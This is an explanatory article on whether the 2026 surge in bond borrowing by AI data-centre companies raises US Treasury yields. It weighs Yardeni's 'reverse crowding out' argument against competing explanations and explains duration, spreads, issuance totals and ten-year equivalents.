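# Does AI companies' borrowing push up US Treasury yields? The "reverse crowding out" argument

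## The claim and the bond-market terms it uses

On 29 August 2026 the American business magazine Fortune reported an argument that the companies building data centres for AI now borrow so much that they push up the interest rate the US government pays on its own debt. *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026) took the argument mainly from a note that the Wall Street strategist Ed Yardeni had published the previous Monday. The argument is called "reverse crowding out" because economists have long worried about the opposite problem, crowding out, in which a government borrows so much that companies struggle to raise money.

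Governments and companies both raise money by selling bonds. The buyer hands over cash, collects interest for a fixed number of years and then gets the cash back. US federal government bonds are called Treasuries, and lenders use them as the benchmark for much other borrowing, including home mortgages. The argument centres on bonds sold by hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres (here Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). For years most of them had plenty of cash and little need to borrow. The government has no such reserve, and Ma puts federal debt at $40 trillion, this fiscal year's deficit at about $2 trillion and the yearly cost of servicing the debt at $1 trillion. Higher yields would raise that cost and widen the deficit, so the government would have to sell more bonds, which could push yields up again.

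Yardeni's argument, as Ma reports it, has four steps:

1. Companies are selling a record volume of investment-grade bonds, the kind that rating agencies judge to have a low risk of default. The 2026 total is on track to pass $2 trillion for the first time.
2. So much supply would ordinarily force companies to offer a bigger premium over Treasuries. Demand for AI-related bonds is so high, however, that the premium has barely widened.
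3. "Capital flowing into corporate bonds is capital not flowing into Treasuries," as Yardeni puts it.
4. The Treasury still has to find a buyer for everything it sells, so Treasury yields must rise until enough investors come forward, which is what traders mean by clearing the market.

Yardeni called the result a "classic crowding-out effect". Jurrien Timmer, director of global macro at the fund manager Fidelity Investments, used the phrase "reverse crowding out" in a post on X, and added that even the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had noticed. Bessent had told CNBC (2026) on 20 August that much of the corporate issuance was "almost yield-agnostic", because the companies expect such high returns from AI that they "don't really care what they're paying". The four steps depend on this indifference, because companies that did care would sell fewer bonds as yields rose, and the pressure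 on the Treasury would ease by itself.

Bessent's own position was milder than this use of it suggests. He spoke of a "short-term competition for capital" and expected AI to raise productivity and so bring interest rates down later. He also said that if he were a company's finance chief, he would consider selling more five-year debt. In a second interview with CNBC (2026), on 31 August, he responded to the talk of crowding by pointing to the productivity boom he expected.

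Ma, too, lists other reasons for the rise in yields: federal deficits with no end in sight, higher oil prices caused by the Iran war, and a strong economy that kept upward pressure on inflation.

Some of the four steps are better supported than others. The record issuance is real, although Ma gives $1.7 trillion as the total for January to July and Yardeni QuickTakes' *AI-Led Economic Boom Driving Yields Higher In US As Japanese Yields Continue* gives the same sum for the twelve months to July. The point about demand was already becoming outdated when Yardeni made it. The investment firm Apollo (2026) calculated that investors had placed nearly $5 of orders for every dollar of hyperscaler bonds in February, and less than $2 in July. Spreads on many of these bonds had been moving gradually towards ordinary investment-grade levels since the autumn of 2025, according to MSCI's *The Limits of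 AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). The claim that capital flowing into one kind of bond does not flow into another is plainly true of a single investor with a fixed sum to invest. It is less obviously true of the whole market, since the money for a Meta bond could come from mortgage bonds, shares or cash rather than Treasuries.

### Yield, duration, spread and term premium

A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, so the yield rises when the price falls. Suppose a Treasury note pays $50 a year for ten years and then repays $1,000. Someone who buys it for $1,000 earns 5% a year. If demand falls and the price drops to about $926, the next buyer gets the same $50 a year plus a $74 gain at the end, for a return of 6% a year. "Treasury yields rose" and "Treasury prices fell" therefore describe the same event. The government pays nothing extra on notes it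 has already sold, but it has to pay more on new ones because nobody will accept 5% from a new note when an old one offers 6%. Changes in yield are measured in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so the rise in this example is 100 basis points.

The same rise in yields lowers the price of a longer bond more. If the note in the example ran for thirty years instead of ten, a rise in its yield from 5% to 6% would cut its price to about $862, a loss of nearly 14%, compared with about 7% for the ten-year note. Duration measures this sensitivity as roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when yields rise by one percentage point. Analysts use it to add up the interest-rate risk of bonds of different lengths, usually in ten-year equivalents, the amount of 10-year Treasury notes that would carry the same risk. In February 2026 the Dallas Fed (2026), one of the regional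 banks of the Federal Reserve, converted a Wall Street forecast of $300 billion in AI-related investment-grade bonds for the year into as much as $360 billion of ten-year equivalents, because so many of the bonds have long maturities. For an investor willing to take only a limited amount of interest-rate risk, a 30-year bond counts toward that limit whether Alphabet or the Treasury sells it.

A company has to pay more than the government, since it is likelier to default and its bonds are harder to resell. The difference is the credit spread:

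corporate yield = Treasury yield of similar maturity + credit spread

In *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, an August 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Patterson and Mallaby compare two Meta bonds with Treasuries. One, with a duration of 4.1 years, paid about 41 basis points more than the equivalent Treasury. The other, which matures in 2066, paid 140 to 180 basis points more than the 30-year Treasury, depending on the day.

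Yardeni's second and fourth steps are claims about this sum. Heavy corporate borrowing has to lower the price of corporate bonds and so raise their yields, and he holds that the increase came through the Treasury yield while the spread did not change. (The companies still pay more, since a higher Treasury yield raises their borrowing costs too.) A narrow spread on top of a rising Treasury yield is consistent with his account, but it would also appear if Treasury yields had risen for an unrelated reason, such as an oil shock, and investors had stayed calm about the companies.

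Dividing a Treasury yield into two parts helps to tell such explanations apart. An investor who wants to lend for ten years can buy a 10-year Treasury note, or lend for a few months at a time and keep renewing. The yield on the 10-year note therefore reflects the short-term rates that investors expect over the ten years, plus a term premium, the extra yield they demand for bearing interest-rate risk. If they expect short-term rates to average 4% and the 10-year note yields 4.7%, the term premium is 0.7 percentage points. News that the Federal Reserve will raise rates affects the yield mainly through expected rates, while a glut of long bonds should affect it through the term premium. Economists at AMRO, a research organisation that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, used this split to study days on which hyperscalers announced new bonds. According to Newsroom America's *AI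 Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026), the 10-year Treasury yield rose by about 3.8 basis points more on those days than on others, and the term premium by about 2.5 basis points more.

### Who crowds out whom

In the traditional account of crowding out, a government sells bonds to cover a large deficit, which raises interest rates and displaces private investment. Some companies that would have borrowed at 5% to build a factory decide against it at 6%. Mallaby calls this "public finance 101" and thinks it accurately describes 2026, with the deficit raising the cost of building AI. He thinks Bessent reverses cause and effect by implying that the companies are causing the government a problem.

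The US government and the hyperscalers funding the AI build-out borrow from the same investors, and each raises the other's borrowing costs. The disagreement over which to blame is partly about whose borrowing to treat as normal. Heavy borrowing by these companies is new and large deficits are not, which is a reason to blame the companies, but their effect on yields could still be small. Tony Rodriguez, head of fixed income strategy at the asset manager Nuveen, doesn't single out either borrower in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition*. He says demand for capital is pushing up rates "for everybody globally".

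The reverse version also differs in how the borrower can respond to higher rates. A company can drop a project, but the Treasury has to cover whatever deficit Congress has left it with, so it sells the bonds anyway and pays more interest. Nothing is literally crowded out, at least at first.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, had raised the possibility in late 2025, the week after Meta sold $30 billion of bonds to pay for a data centre in Louisiana. In the column, which Zawya republished, he asked whether corporate spending on AI would start to compete with the government for borrowed funds. Dolan also included some history that is missing from the four steps. Jason Thomas at the investment firm Carlyle had calculated that US companies borrowed 15% of GDP from investors in earlier decades, but that between 2009 and the pandemic they in effect lent 22% of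 GDP through cash hoards, share buybacks and special dividends. That freed private money to buy government debt. If AI spending uses up the cash, the Treasury loses this help even before the companies sell any bonds. Dolan did not think Meta's sale would change much on its own.

On 10 January 2026 Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, framed the issue as a question about the marginal buyer, the investor who must be persuaded to buy if the last bonds on offer are to sell. His note for Apollo, *Growing IG Issuance Will Put Upward Pressure on Rates and Credit Spreads* (2026), collected forecasts from ten banks, which expected companies to sell between $1.6 trillion and $2.25 trillion of investment-grade bonds during the year. Slok wrote that there would be upward pressure on the general level of interest rates if the buyers moved money out of Treasuries, and on mortgage spreads if they moved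 it out of mortgage bonds. He expected pressure on both rates and credit spreads, whereas Yardeni, seven months later, expected the adjustment to come in Treasury yields. Fortune covered Slok's note the day it appeared. In *As U.S. debt soars past $38 trillion, the flood of corporate bonds*, Ma (2026) warned that Treasury yields would have to stay attractive to compete with corporate bonds.

On 10 March, companies sold more than $65 billion of investment-grade bonds, a one-day record, with Amazon alone raising $37 billion. Deutsche Bank analysts cited in *U.S. debt is competing with a record supply of corporate bonds* (Ma, 2026) thought the sales had put some upward pressure on the 10-year Treasury yield, which rose 6 basis points that day, to 4.16% at its high. By June the idea that AI borrowing was raising yields was common enough for the bond manager PIMCO to call it "overstated" and attribute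 the rise in long-term yields mainly to changing expectations about the Federal Reserve. On 17 August, twelve days before the Fortune article, National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026) reported that many investors and analysts saw AI borrowing "playing a growing role".

### Three claims of rising strength

"AI borrowing pushes up Treasury yields" can mean that it raises them by some amount, that it raises them a lot, or that it is the main reason they rose in 2026. People easily confuse these claims, and often cite evidence for the weakest to support the strongest.

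The easiest version of the claim to defend is that AI borrowing adds something to Treasury yields. Patterson, who thinks deficits matter more, accepts that AI debt could be raising yields "at the margin". Yulia Alekseeva, head of fixed income at MissionSquare Investments, told Axios that corporate supply competes directly with long-dated Treasuries, though she said the corporate market is too small to absorb a full rotation out of government debt. Any effect that researchers can distinguish from zero would be enough to support this version, and AMRO's 3.8 basis points meet that standard.

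Whether it adds a lot depends on how much yields have risen. The 10-year yield's high on the day of Amazon's sale in March was 4.16%, and it passed 5.2% on 24 September, an increase of about 100 basis points. Compared with that increase, 5 basis points would be small and 30 would be a lot. Yardeni's statement that the AI revolution is "causing Treasury yields to rise" suggests an effect closer to the larger figure but doesn't include a number.

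The strongest claim appears in Huxiu's *AI正在让美债崩溃，即便最后成功也将被征收重税* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the financial news service Wallstreetcn. Huxiu's summary line gives record sales of very long bonds by AI companies as the main cause of the September surge. The article itself accepts that deficits, oil prices and the Federal Reserve's rate increases also matter, and argues that a rival borrower indifferent to price sets this episode apart. This is a weaker claim, because it makes AI borrowing the new cause but not necessarily the main one.

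Yardeni's longstanding view is that the surge in yields "largely reflected" stronger growth in nominal GDP, the size of the economy before any correction for inflation, so he does not hold the strongest claim (Yardeni, 15 October 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). Six weeks before he restated that view, Bessent had called the rise "a growth story" (reported in Axios, 2026, *What higher interest rates are telling us*). In mid-October, Treasury yields fell just as the bonds of riskier AI borrowers slumped, and Yardeni took this flight to safety as confirmation (Yardeni, 2026, *US MARKET CALL*). This evidence is awkward because his August argument also predicts that investors who leave corporate bonds for Treasuries should push Treasury yields down.

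The growth explanation also involves AI, since Yardeni regards the AI build-out as a major driver of that growth. AI could be the main reason yields rose in 2026 even if the bonds that pay for it account for only a few basis points of the rise.

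## How much the AI companies borrow, and for how long

How much of the rise in yields the bonds could explain depends first on how much the companies have borrowed. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together sold an average of $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, according to Bank of America figures that Tracy (2026) reported for Reuters. In 2025 they sold $121 billion. By mid-November 2026 they had sold more than $200 billion of dollar bonds that year, and bonds in euros, Canadian dollars and other currencies brought the total close to $300 billion.

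### Why companies with so much cash borrow

A company's operating cash flow is the money its business brings in, minus the cost of running it. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on buildings, chips and other lasting equipment, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve's view that strong cash flows kept the hyperscalers' need for debt down until this year.

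The hyperscalers' capex has caught up with the cash they generate. Murugaboopathy (2026) reported for Reuters in July that Goldman Sachs expected them to spend about $750 billion on capex in 2026 and generate roughly $778 billion in cash. That cash would just about cover the capex, yet Goldman also expected them to issue debt worth about a third of their capex. They may still borrow because capex and cash differ widely between companies, and because they also use cash for dividends, share buybacks and repaying old debts.

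*The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) has more recent figures for three of the companies. In the quarter that ended in September, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, which left it about $35 billion short. Alphabet reported free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Oracle's was minus $5.4 billion, after capital spending of $28.5 billion.

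Forecasters expect a bigger gap in 2027. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) puts that year's capex at more than $1 trillion, and Goldman expects bond sales of $400 billion. Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. If so, their borrowing needs could begin to fall in 2028, Brill writes in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026).

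Brill, whose firm may hold these bonds, also offers the reassurance that the hyperscalers' annual earnings have grown nearly as much as their total debt. Since the end of 2024, their debt has grown by $365 billion and their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) by $323 billion. By the usual standards, they aren't overstretched. But EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out, which is high for companies that buy chips on this scale.

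### Why the published totals differ

Totals for AI companies' borrowing in 2026 range from $160 billion to more than $680 billion, mostly because they differ in what they include. The narrower totals agree closely.

The fund manager Aviva Investors, in *Bond voyage* (2026), put hyperscaler bond sales at roughly $170 billion as of 26 June, more than a third of it in currencies other than the dollar. Amazon sold another $25 billion in July, and Murugaboopathy put the total for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at $194 billion as of 7 July. Alphabet sold more bonds in early August. By 10 August the French bank BNP Paribas had counted $220 billion, according to a Reuters article carried by CTV News (2026).

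AMRO's $160 billion is lower than these figures, even though it covers a longer period, January to September, because AMRO counts only bonds in dollars. In Brill's figures, Amazon borrowed $63 billion in dollars and about $36 billion in other currencies, Alphabet borrowed $45 billion in dollars and about $35 billion in other currencies, and Meta and Oracle borrowed $25 billion each, all in dollars. The dollar bonds add up to $158 billion, close to AMRO's figure, and the total in all currencies is about $229 billion.

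Brill's article appeared on 30 November, but its figures are at least a month older. It describes Microsoft as the one major hyperscaler that has issued no debt this year, and it gives Meta and Oracle the same $25 billion that Aviva recorded in June. Moltzen reports that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised $50 billion and €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November, and that Alphabet added 6 billion Canadian dollars on 19 November. Adding these to Brill's figures gives about $208 billion in dollar debt and close to $300 billion in all currencies. EconoTimes gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five companies, and the two ends look very much like the totals before and after the week of 29 October.

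The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion over the whole year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank counts SpaceX as a sixth hyperscaler (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). The companies had therefore roughly reached the Bank's forecast with a month of the year to go. They had already passed several earlier forecasts, including Goldman's July forecast of $250 billion and Bank of America's, which it had raised to $175 billion early in the year.

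The totals are much larger if they count every borrower connected with AI, including chip makers, data-centre developers and companies with weak credit ratings. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives $599 billion worldwide by 29 November, against $226 billion in all of 2025. This includes bonds, private debt and leveraged loans (bank-arranged loans to companies that already have a lot of debt). Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's total for "advanced computing" had passed $680 billion by October. According to EconoTimes, the Fed includes bonds that only large institutions may buy, but excludes some debt that companies place privately with a few investors. The Fed's total is higher at an earlier date despite that exclusion, so its definition of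 AI-related borrowing must be wider in other respects.

| Source of the count | Borrowers | Debt included | Period in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMRO, in Newsroom America | Five hyperscalers | Bonds in dollars | January to September | About $160 billion |
| BNP Paribas, in CTV News | Hyperscalers | Bonds, apparently in all currencies | To 10 August | $220 billion |
| Brill, added up | Four hyperscalers, with Microsoft at zero | Bonds in all currencies | Before the sales of late October | $229 billion |
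| Bank of England, in Morningstar | Six hyperscalers, with SpaceX | Bonds | Whole year (forecast) | Over $305 billion |
| 金融界 | All AI-related borrowers | Bonds, leveraged loans and private debt | To 29 November | $599 billion |
| Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | "Advanced computing" | Public bonds and some private placements | To October | Over $680 billion |

The published percentages aren't directly comparable either. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers at around 8% of investment-grade corporate issuance, while the Fed puts advanced computing at about 31%. The Fed counts more AI borrowers and leaves banks and other financial companies out of the total. The Bank's 8% implies a market of about $3.8 trillion, which is too large to be the United States alone.

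Growth rates calculated only up to August can also mislead, because the companies did most of their 2025 borrowing in the autumn. BNP Paribas's $220 billion is more than seventeen times the $12.5 billion it gives for the same part of 2025, a far bigger jump than a comparison of full years would show.

### AI's share of the record in corporate bonds

Yardeni's first step was about all corporate bonds, for which two published totals conflict. Ma's Fortune article gave $1.7 trillion for January to July, while Axios gave $1.36 trillion, citing SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association. Both reported a rise of about 27%.

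Ma's total is more believable for the whole corporate market, because Brill's article gives a later SIFMA figure of $1.9 trillion through August. Reaching that from $1.7 trillion would require $200 billion of sales in August, a little less than the year's monthly average, while reaching it from $1.36 trillion would require $540 billion. The lower figure probably stops earlier or covers only part of the market, perhaps investment-grade bonds alone. The $1.7 trillion is also unlikely to be the total for the twelve months to July, as Yardeni QuickTakes had it, because there would then have been almost no sales from August to December 2025.

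SIFMA's total was up 29.8% on the year before, or about $435 billion. The hyperscalers sold roughly $158 billion of dollar bonds in 2026, nearly all of it by the end of August, compared with at most $12.5 billion in the same part of 2025. They therefore account for about a third of the increase, although they are less than a tenth of the total. (The third is approximate because the figures come from different compilers.) Brill also mentions heavy borrowing for mergers and acquisitions. Even if the increase in corporate bond sales does push up Treasury yields, much of that increase has little to do with hyperscalers.

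### Borrowing that the bond totals miss

Some of the money for data centres never appears as a hyperscaler's debt. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, an article from the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks), describes a common arrangement. Several investors set up a separate company to own the data centre, and that company borrows through private placements. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake, commits to a long lease or to buying the centre's capacity, and may add guarantees. Lenders rely on these commitments even though the new company owes the debt. *Building AI on credit* (Eren 2026) finds that long-term debt and arrangements of this kind are paying for a rising share of AI capex.

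The AI companies' lease, guarantee and contract commitments are now larger than their ordinary debt. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed found more than $1 trillion of leases that seven companies (the five hyperscalers plus the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom) have signed but not yet started. It also found over $2 trillion in guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige a company to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. The Fed governor Michael Barr expects the seven companies' ordinary debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

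The $3 trillion shouldn't be added to the bond totals. The Fed warns that the figure isn't directly comparable with debt, since it takes no account of how far in the future the payments fall. Adding it could also count the same data centre twice, because a developer may borrow against a lease that the hyperscaler has already promised to pay. And a promise takes no money away from Treasuries until somebody borrows against it. ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) reports that Amazon announced an $80 billion credit line around the start of November. That also takes no money away from Treasuries until Amazon draws on it.

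A separate company's loans compete for investors' savings like any other debt. But many private loans have floating interest rates, so they add little to the interest-rate risk that investors have to hold.

### Why the bonds run for so long

The hyperscalers' bonds are unusually long as well as numerous. AMRO calculated that the dollar bonds they issued in 2026 have an average maturity of 16.5 years, weighted by size. TwentyFour Asset Management found that 41% of their 2025 and 2026 issuance matures in more than 15 years, against 16% for a broad index of US corporate bonds. The shares above 26 years are 31.2% and 13.0%. The index includes old bonds as well as new ones, which exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a 30-year bond issued in 2008 now has only 12 years left. But the gap is too wide for age alone to explain.

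Some of these bonds have very long terms. Meta and Oracle have sold bonds that mature in 2066, and Amazon has sold some that mature in 2076. Alphabet sold £1 billion of 100-year bonds in Britain, the first from a technology company since Motorola's in 1997. TwentyFour thinks Alphabet chose sterling because Britain is one of the few places where investors regularly want such bonds.

Microsoft was the exception for most of the year. TwentyFour noted that Microsoft's debt was much shorter-term and that the company hadn't yet used long-term bonds to pay for its capex in 2026 and 2027, so TwentyFour expected it to issue more of them. Microsoft then issued long-term bonds at the end of October.

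TwentyFour gives two reasons for the preference. The first is that data centres last a long time, so a company can match a 30- to 50-year asset with a 30- to 50-year debt. This works for land, buildings and power connections, but not for the chips, which are a large part of the cost and which companies usually write off over about five or six years. A bond that matures in 2066 will outlast six or seven sets of chips, so the company will have to pay for each new set while still paying interest on the bond that bought the first.

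The other reason is the return the companies expect. TwentyFour calculates that the hyperscalers have earned an average of 17.75% a year on their invested capital over two decades, and compares this with borrowing costs of 5.5% to 7%. With that margin, a company has little reason to decide against issuing a long bond because it costs half a percentage point more. This would help explain the indifference to yields that Bessent described.

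But the 17.75% may be a poor guide to what the new data centres will earn. It comes mostly from years when, as Brill points out, investors regarded many of these companies as "asset-light" businesses that needed little equipment. Some companies are also now borrowing at rates above TwentyFour's range. According to Moltzen, Oracle is paying 8.65% and Meta 7.35% on notes due in 2046.

The cash-flow forecasts also suggest a simpler motive for borrowing long. A company that sold two-year notes in 2026 would have to repay them in 2028, when Brill still expects the hyperscalers to be spending more than they take in. Long bonds put off repayment until the data centres have had time to earn money. CTV News quotes George Catrambone, who runs fixed income for the Americas at the asset manager DWS, as saying that companies that used to borrow fairly little, and mostly for short periods, now borrow a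 lot and for much longer.

### The comparison with Treasury borrowing

AMRO compared the companies' $160 billion in bonds with the $800 billion that the Treasury raised in 10-, 20- and 30-year securities over the same nine months. The companies' bonds came to one-fifth of that amount. The fraction would have been very different if AMRO had chosen other Treasury debt for the comparison.

The hyperscalers' dollar bonds amount to about 1% or less of the Treasury's gross issuance, meaning everything it sells before subtracting repayments. Gross issuance runs to tens of trillions of dollars a year, but most of it consists of Treasury bills, which fall due within a year and which the government keeps replacing with new ones. An investor whose bill falls due can use the cash to buy the next one, so most of these sales don't require any new money.

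Net issuance is new borrowing minus repayments. For the Treasury, it roughly equals the deficit, which Ma put at about $2 trillion a year, or $1.5 trillion over nine months. AMRO's $160 billion is about 11% of the nine-month figure. The companies' gross and net issuance are still nearly the same because they have so few old bonds to repay. The 2027 repayments that Moltzen lists for Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet total about $15 billion.

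The same adjustment would raise AMRO's figure of one-fifth. Some of the Treasury's new long-term securities replace maturing ones, while nearly all of the hyperscalers' bonds are additional borrowing. If, for illustration, a quarter of the $800 billion replaced maturing securities, the Treasury's net sales would be $600 billion. The hyperscalers' bonds would equal 27% of that amount, instead of 20% of the full $800 billion.

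AMRO's comparison also has a bias in the other direction, possibly a larger one, because it compares all of the companies' dollar bonds, including the short ones, with only the Treasury's long ones. If TwentyFour's 41% applies to the $160 billion, about $66 billion of it runs for more than 15 years, which is 8% of the Treasury's $800 billion. The companies' 10-year bonds belong in the comparison as well, so the proper share is between 8% and 20% before allowing for repayments.

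Counting bonds in other currencies would raise all these shares. The hyperscalers' total borrowing for 2026 is close to $300 billion, or about 15% of the federal deficit. But their euro and sterling bonds compete most directly with European and British government debt, and affect Treasury yields only through investors who move money between countries.

Sorting bonds into long and short is crude because it treats a 10-year note and a 50-year bond as the same. Ten-year equivalents distinguish between them.

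## How long-dated corporate bonds add interest-rate risk to the market

Ten-year equivalents measure interest-rate risk instead of dollars, and there is a good case that this risk is what competes with Treasuries. When Meta sells $10 billion of bonds, it soon spends the money on land, chips and builders, and the people it pays put the money in bank accounts or in funds that buy Treasury bills. Savers as a group then have about as much cash as before, plus $10 billion of Meta bonds. If those bonds run for thirty years, some savers now own an asset that would lose about 14% of its value if yields rose by one percentage point, and the people Meta paid may not want to take that risk.

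The newsletter ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS (2026), in *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields*, argues along these lines against the idea that Oracle and the government are fighting over a fixed pile of savings. Banks create deposits when they lend, and a government deficit adds to what the private sector owns. What may be in short supply is investors' willingness to bear interest-rate risk at the current price. (The AI build-out also competes for workers and electricity, which can raise interest rates in a different way.)

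This argument is stronger than Yardeni's, which is that capital flows into corporate bonds instead of Treasuries. It holds even if nobody sells a Treasury to buy a Meta bond, because investors as a group still hold more interest-rate risk and may want a higher return for it. It also implies that the effect should appear mainly in long-term yields. If Meta borrowed the same $10 billion for six months at a time, long-term yields should hardly move, since a six-month note loses only about half a percent of its value when yields rise by a percentage point.

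### Converting bonds into ten-year equivalents

The conversion needs the size of the bond and two durations:

ten-year equivalents = face value × duration of the bond ÷ duration of a 10-year Treasury note

Take $10 billion of 30-year bonds that yield 6%, which is within the range of 5.5% to 7% that TwentyFour Asset Management gives for the hyperscalers' borrowing costs. If the bonds sell at face value and pay interest twice a year, their duration is 13.8. A 10-year Treasury note that yields 5% has a duration of 7.8. The bonds therefore carry as much interest-rate risk as $17.7 billion of 10-year notes:

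$10 billion × 13.8 ÷ 7.8 = $17.7 billion

A rise of one basis point in yields would cost the owners of either holding about $13.8 million.

The same calculation for other maturities gives these results:

| $10 billion of | Assumed yield | Duration | Ten-year equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year corporate notes | 6% | 4.3 | $5.5 billion |
| 10-year corporate bonds | 6% | 7.4 | $9.5 billion |
| 30-year corporate bonds | 6% | 13.8 | $17.7 billion |
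| 50-year corporate bonds | 6% | 15.8 | $20.3 billion |
| 100-year corporate bonds | 6% | 16.6 | $21.3 billion |
| 30-year Treasury bonds | 5.25% | 15.0 | $19.2 billion |

The 50- and 100-year bonds add little more risk than 30-year ones, because a payment due in 2076 is worth very little today. The choice between five years and thirty matters far more. A company that took up Bessent's suggestion of five-year debt would add less than a third as much risk as if it borrowed the same amount for 30 years. Higher yields also reduce the risk. At 7% instead of 6%, the 30-year corporate bonds would come to only $16 billion in ten-year equivalents.

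By late May 2026, the hyperscalers had sold about $21 billion of 10-year bonds and $32 billion of 30-year bonds, according to PIMCO. Using the durations in the table, these sales equal $20 billion and $57 billion in ten-year equivalents, so the 30-year bonds raised 60% of the money but supplied nearly three-quarters of the interest-rate risk. Technology and AI borrowers more broadly accounted for about 19% of investment-grade bond sales by August, but 38% of sales of bonds longer than ten years, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Record supply meets disciplined buyers* (2026).

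### How the risk reaches investors

The Dallas Fed's estimate of $360 billion in ten-year equivalents comes from *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a February 2026 note by its staff members De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls. The note describes three channels: bonds that companies sell directly, loans that companies convert with swaps, and bank bonds that the AI companies' bonds displace.

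In a direct sale, the company issues a fixed-rate bond and keeps paying the fixed rate. De Vere and colleagues think data-centre owners prefer fixed rates because a data centre's income doesn't rise and fall with interest rates over the business cycle, so a floating rate would make profits less steady. The pension fund or insurer that buys the bond bears the interest-rate risk unless it hedges. Oracle used to be a fairly minor issuer of long-term debt, but by June Ramaswamy was describing it in BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* as one of the largest suppliers of interest-rate risk among investment-grade companies.

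Private loans can also add interest-rate risk to the market, even though they usually have floating rates, because borrowers often use interest-rate swaps to fix their payments. For example, a data-centre company might borrow $1 billion at the short-term rate plus 3%, then agree with a swap dealer, usually a large bank, to pay a fixed 4.5% on $1 billion and receive the short-term rate. The company's total cost is then 7.5%, whatever happens to the short-term rate. If that rate rises from 4% to 6%, the loan costs 9% instead of 7%, but the dealer pays the company 2 percentage points more.

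The dealer now receives a fixed rate and pays a floating one, so it loses when interest rates rise, much as the owner of a long-term bond would. Dealers generally don't want to keep this risk, so they look for a client that wants to receive fixed payments, such as an insurer with long-dated obligations, or they sell Treasuries as a hedge. The risk passes to that client or to whoever buys the Treasuries. De Vere and colleagues call this synthetic duration supply because it has the effect of a long-term bond sale without an actual sale of such a bond.

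Companies have reasons to do this even when they could sell long bonds. Ramaswamy explained in the BNN Bloomberg article that many institutions limit how much they lend to any one company and how much duration they hold. A company that has reached those limits can issue short-term or floating-rate debt instead and use swaps to fix its costs for longer.

The effect of displaced bank bonds is harder to see. Banks and other financial firms sold about 38% of investment-grade bonds in 2025, and they tend to prefer floating-rate debt. A bank that sells a 10-year fixed-rate bond therefore usually arranges a swap in which it receives fixed payments and pays floating ones. The dealer on the other side gets its fixed payments from investors such as hedge funds, which buy Treasuries with borrowed money and swap the fixed interest for floating. Fixed interest thus passes from the Treasury to the hedge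 fund, the dealer, the bank and finally the bank's bondholder, who in effect takes over the interest-rate risk of a Treasury.

Now suppose Alphabet sells the investor a 10-year bond and the bank doesn't sell one. Total corporate bond sales are the same, and the investor bears as much interest-rate risk as before. But Alphabet keeps its debt at a fixed rate, so it doesn't need a swap like the bank's. Without that swap, another investor has to take over the interest-rate risk of the hedge fund's Treasuries.

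De Vere and colleagues don't estimate the size of this channel, and adding an estimate to the $360 billion would risk double-counting, since that total already includes Alphabet's bond. The displacement matters because it doesn't offset the interest-rate risk that Alphabet's bond adds to the market. MSCI describes banks' swapped bonds as duration-neutral, meaning that they add no interest-rate risk, so a bank that holds back doesn't reduce the market's risk. If Alphabet displaced a railway that would have sold an ordinary fixed-rate bond of the same maturity, the two changes would roughly cancel out.

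### How much risk the borrowing adds

The $360 billion is an upper estimate, based on $300 billion of bond sales. The ratio of 1.2 between them implies an average duration of about 9.4, roughly that of a 14-year bond. De Vere and colleagues estimated that the $360 billion equals about an eighth of the interest-rate risk in everything the Treasury sells. BNN Bloomberg reported that by June Ramaswamy had raised his estimate to roughly 15%, which he called "a huge number".

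Their estimate for swaps is much less certain because it relies on what market participants told De Vere and colleagues. The participants said that swaps may have added $50 billion or more in ten-year equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. BNN Bloomberg compares this with the $540 billion of 10-year notes that the Treasury sold in a year, but a quarterly figure should be compared with quarterly sales, which averaged $135 billion. The $50 billion is 37% of that, and closer to 7% of the Treasury's whole supply of interest-rate risk. Ramaswamy thought in June that swapping had probably increased.

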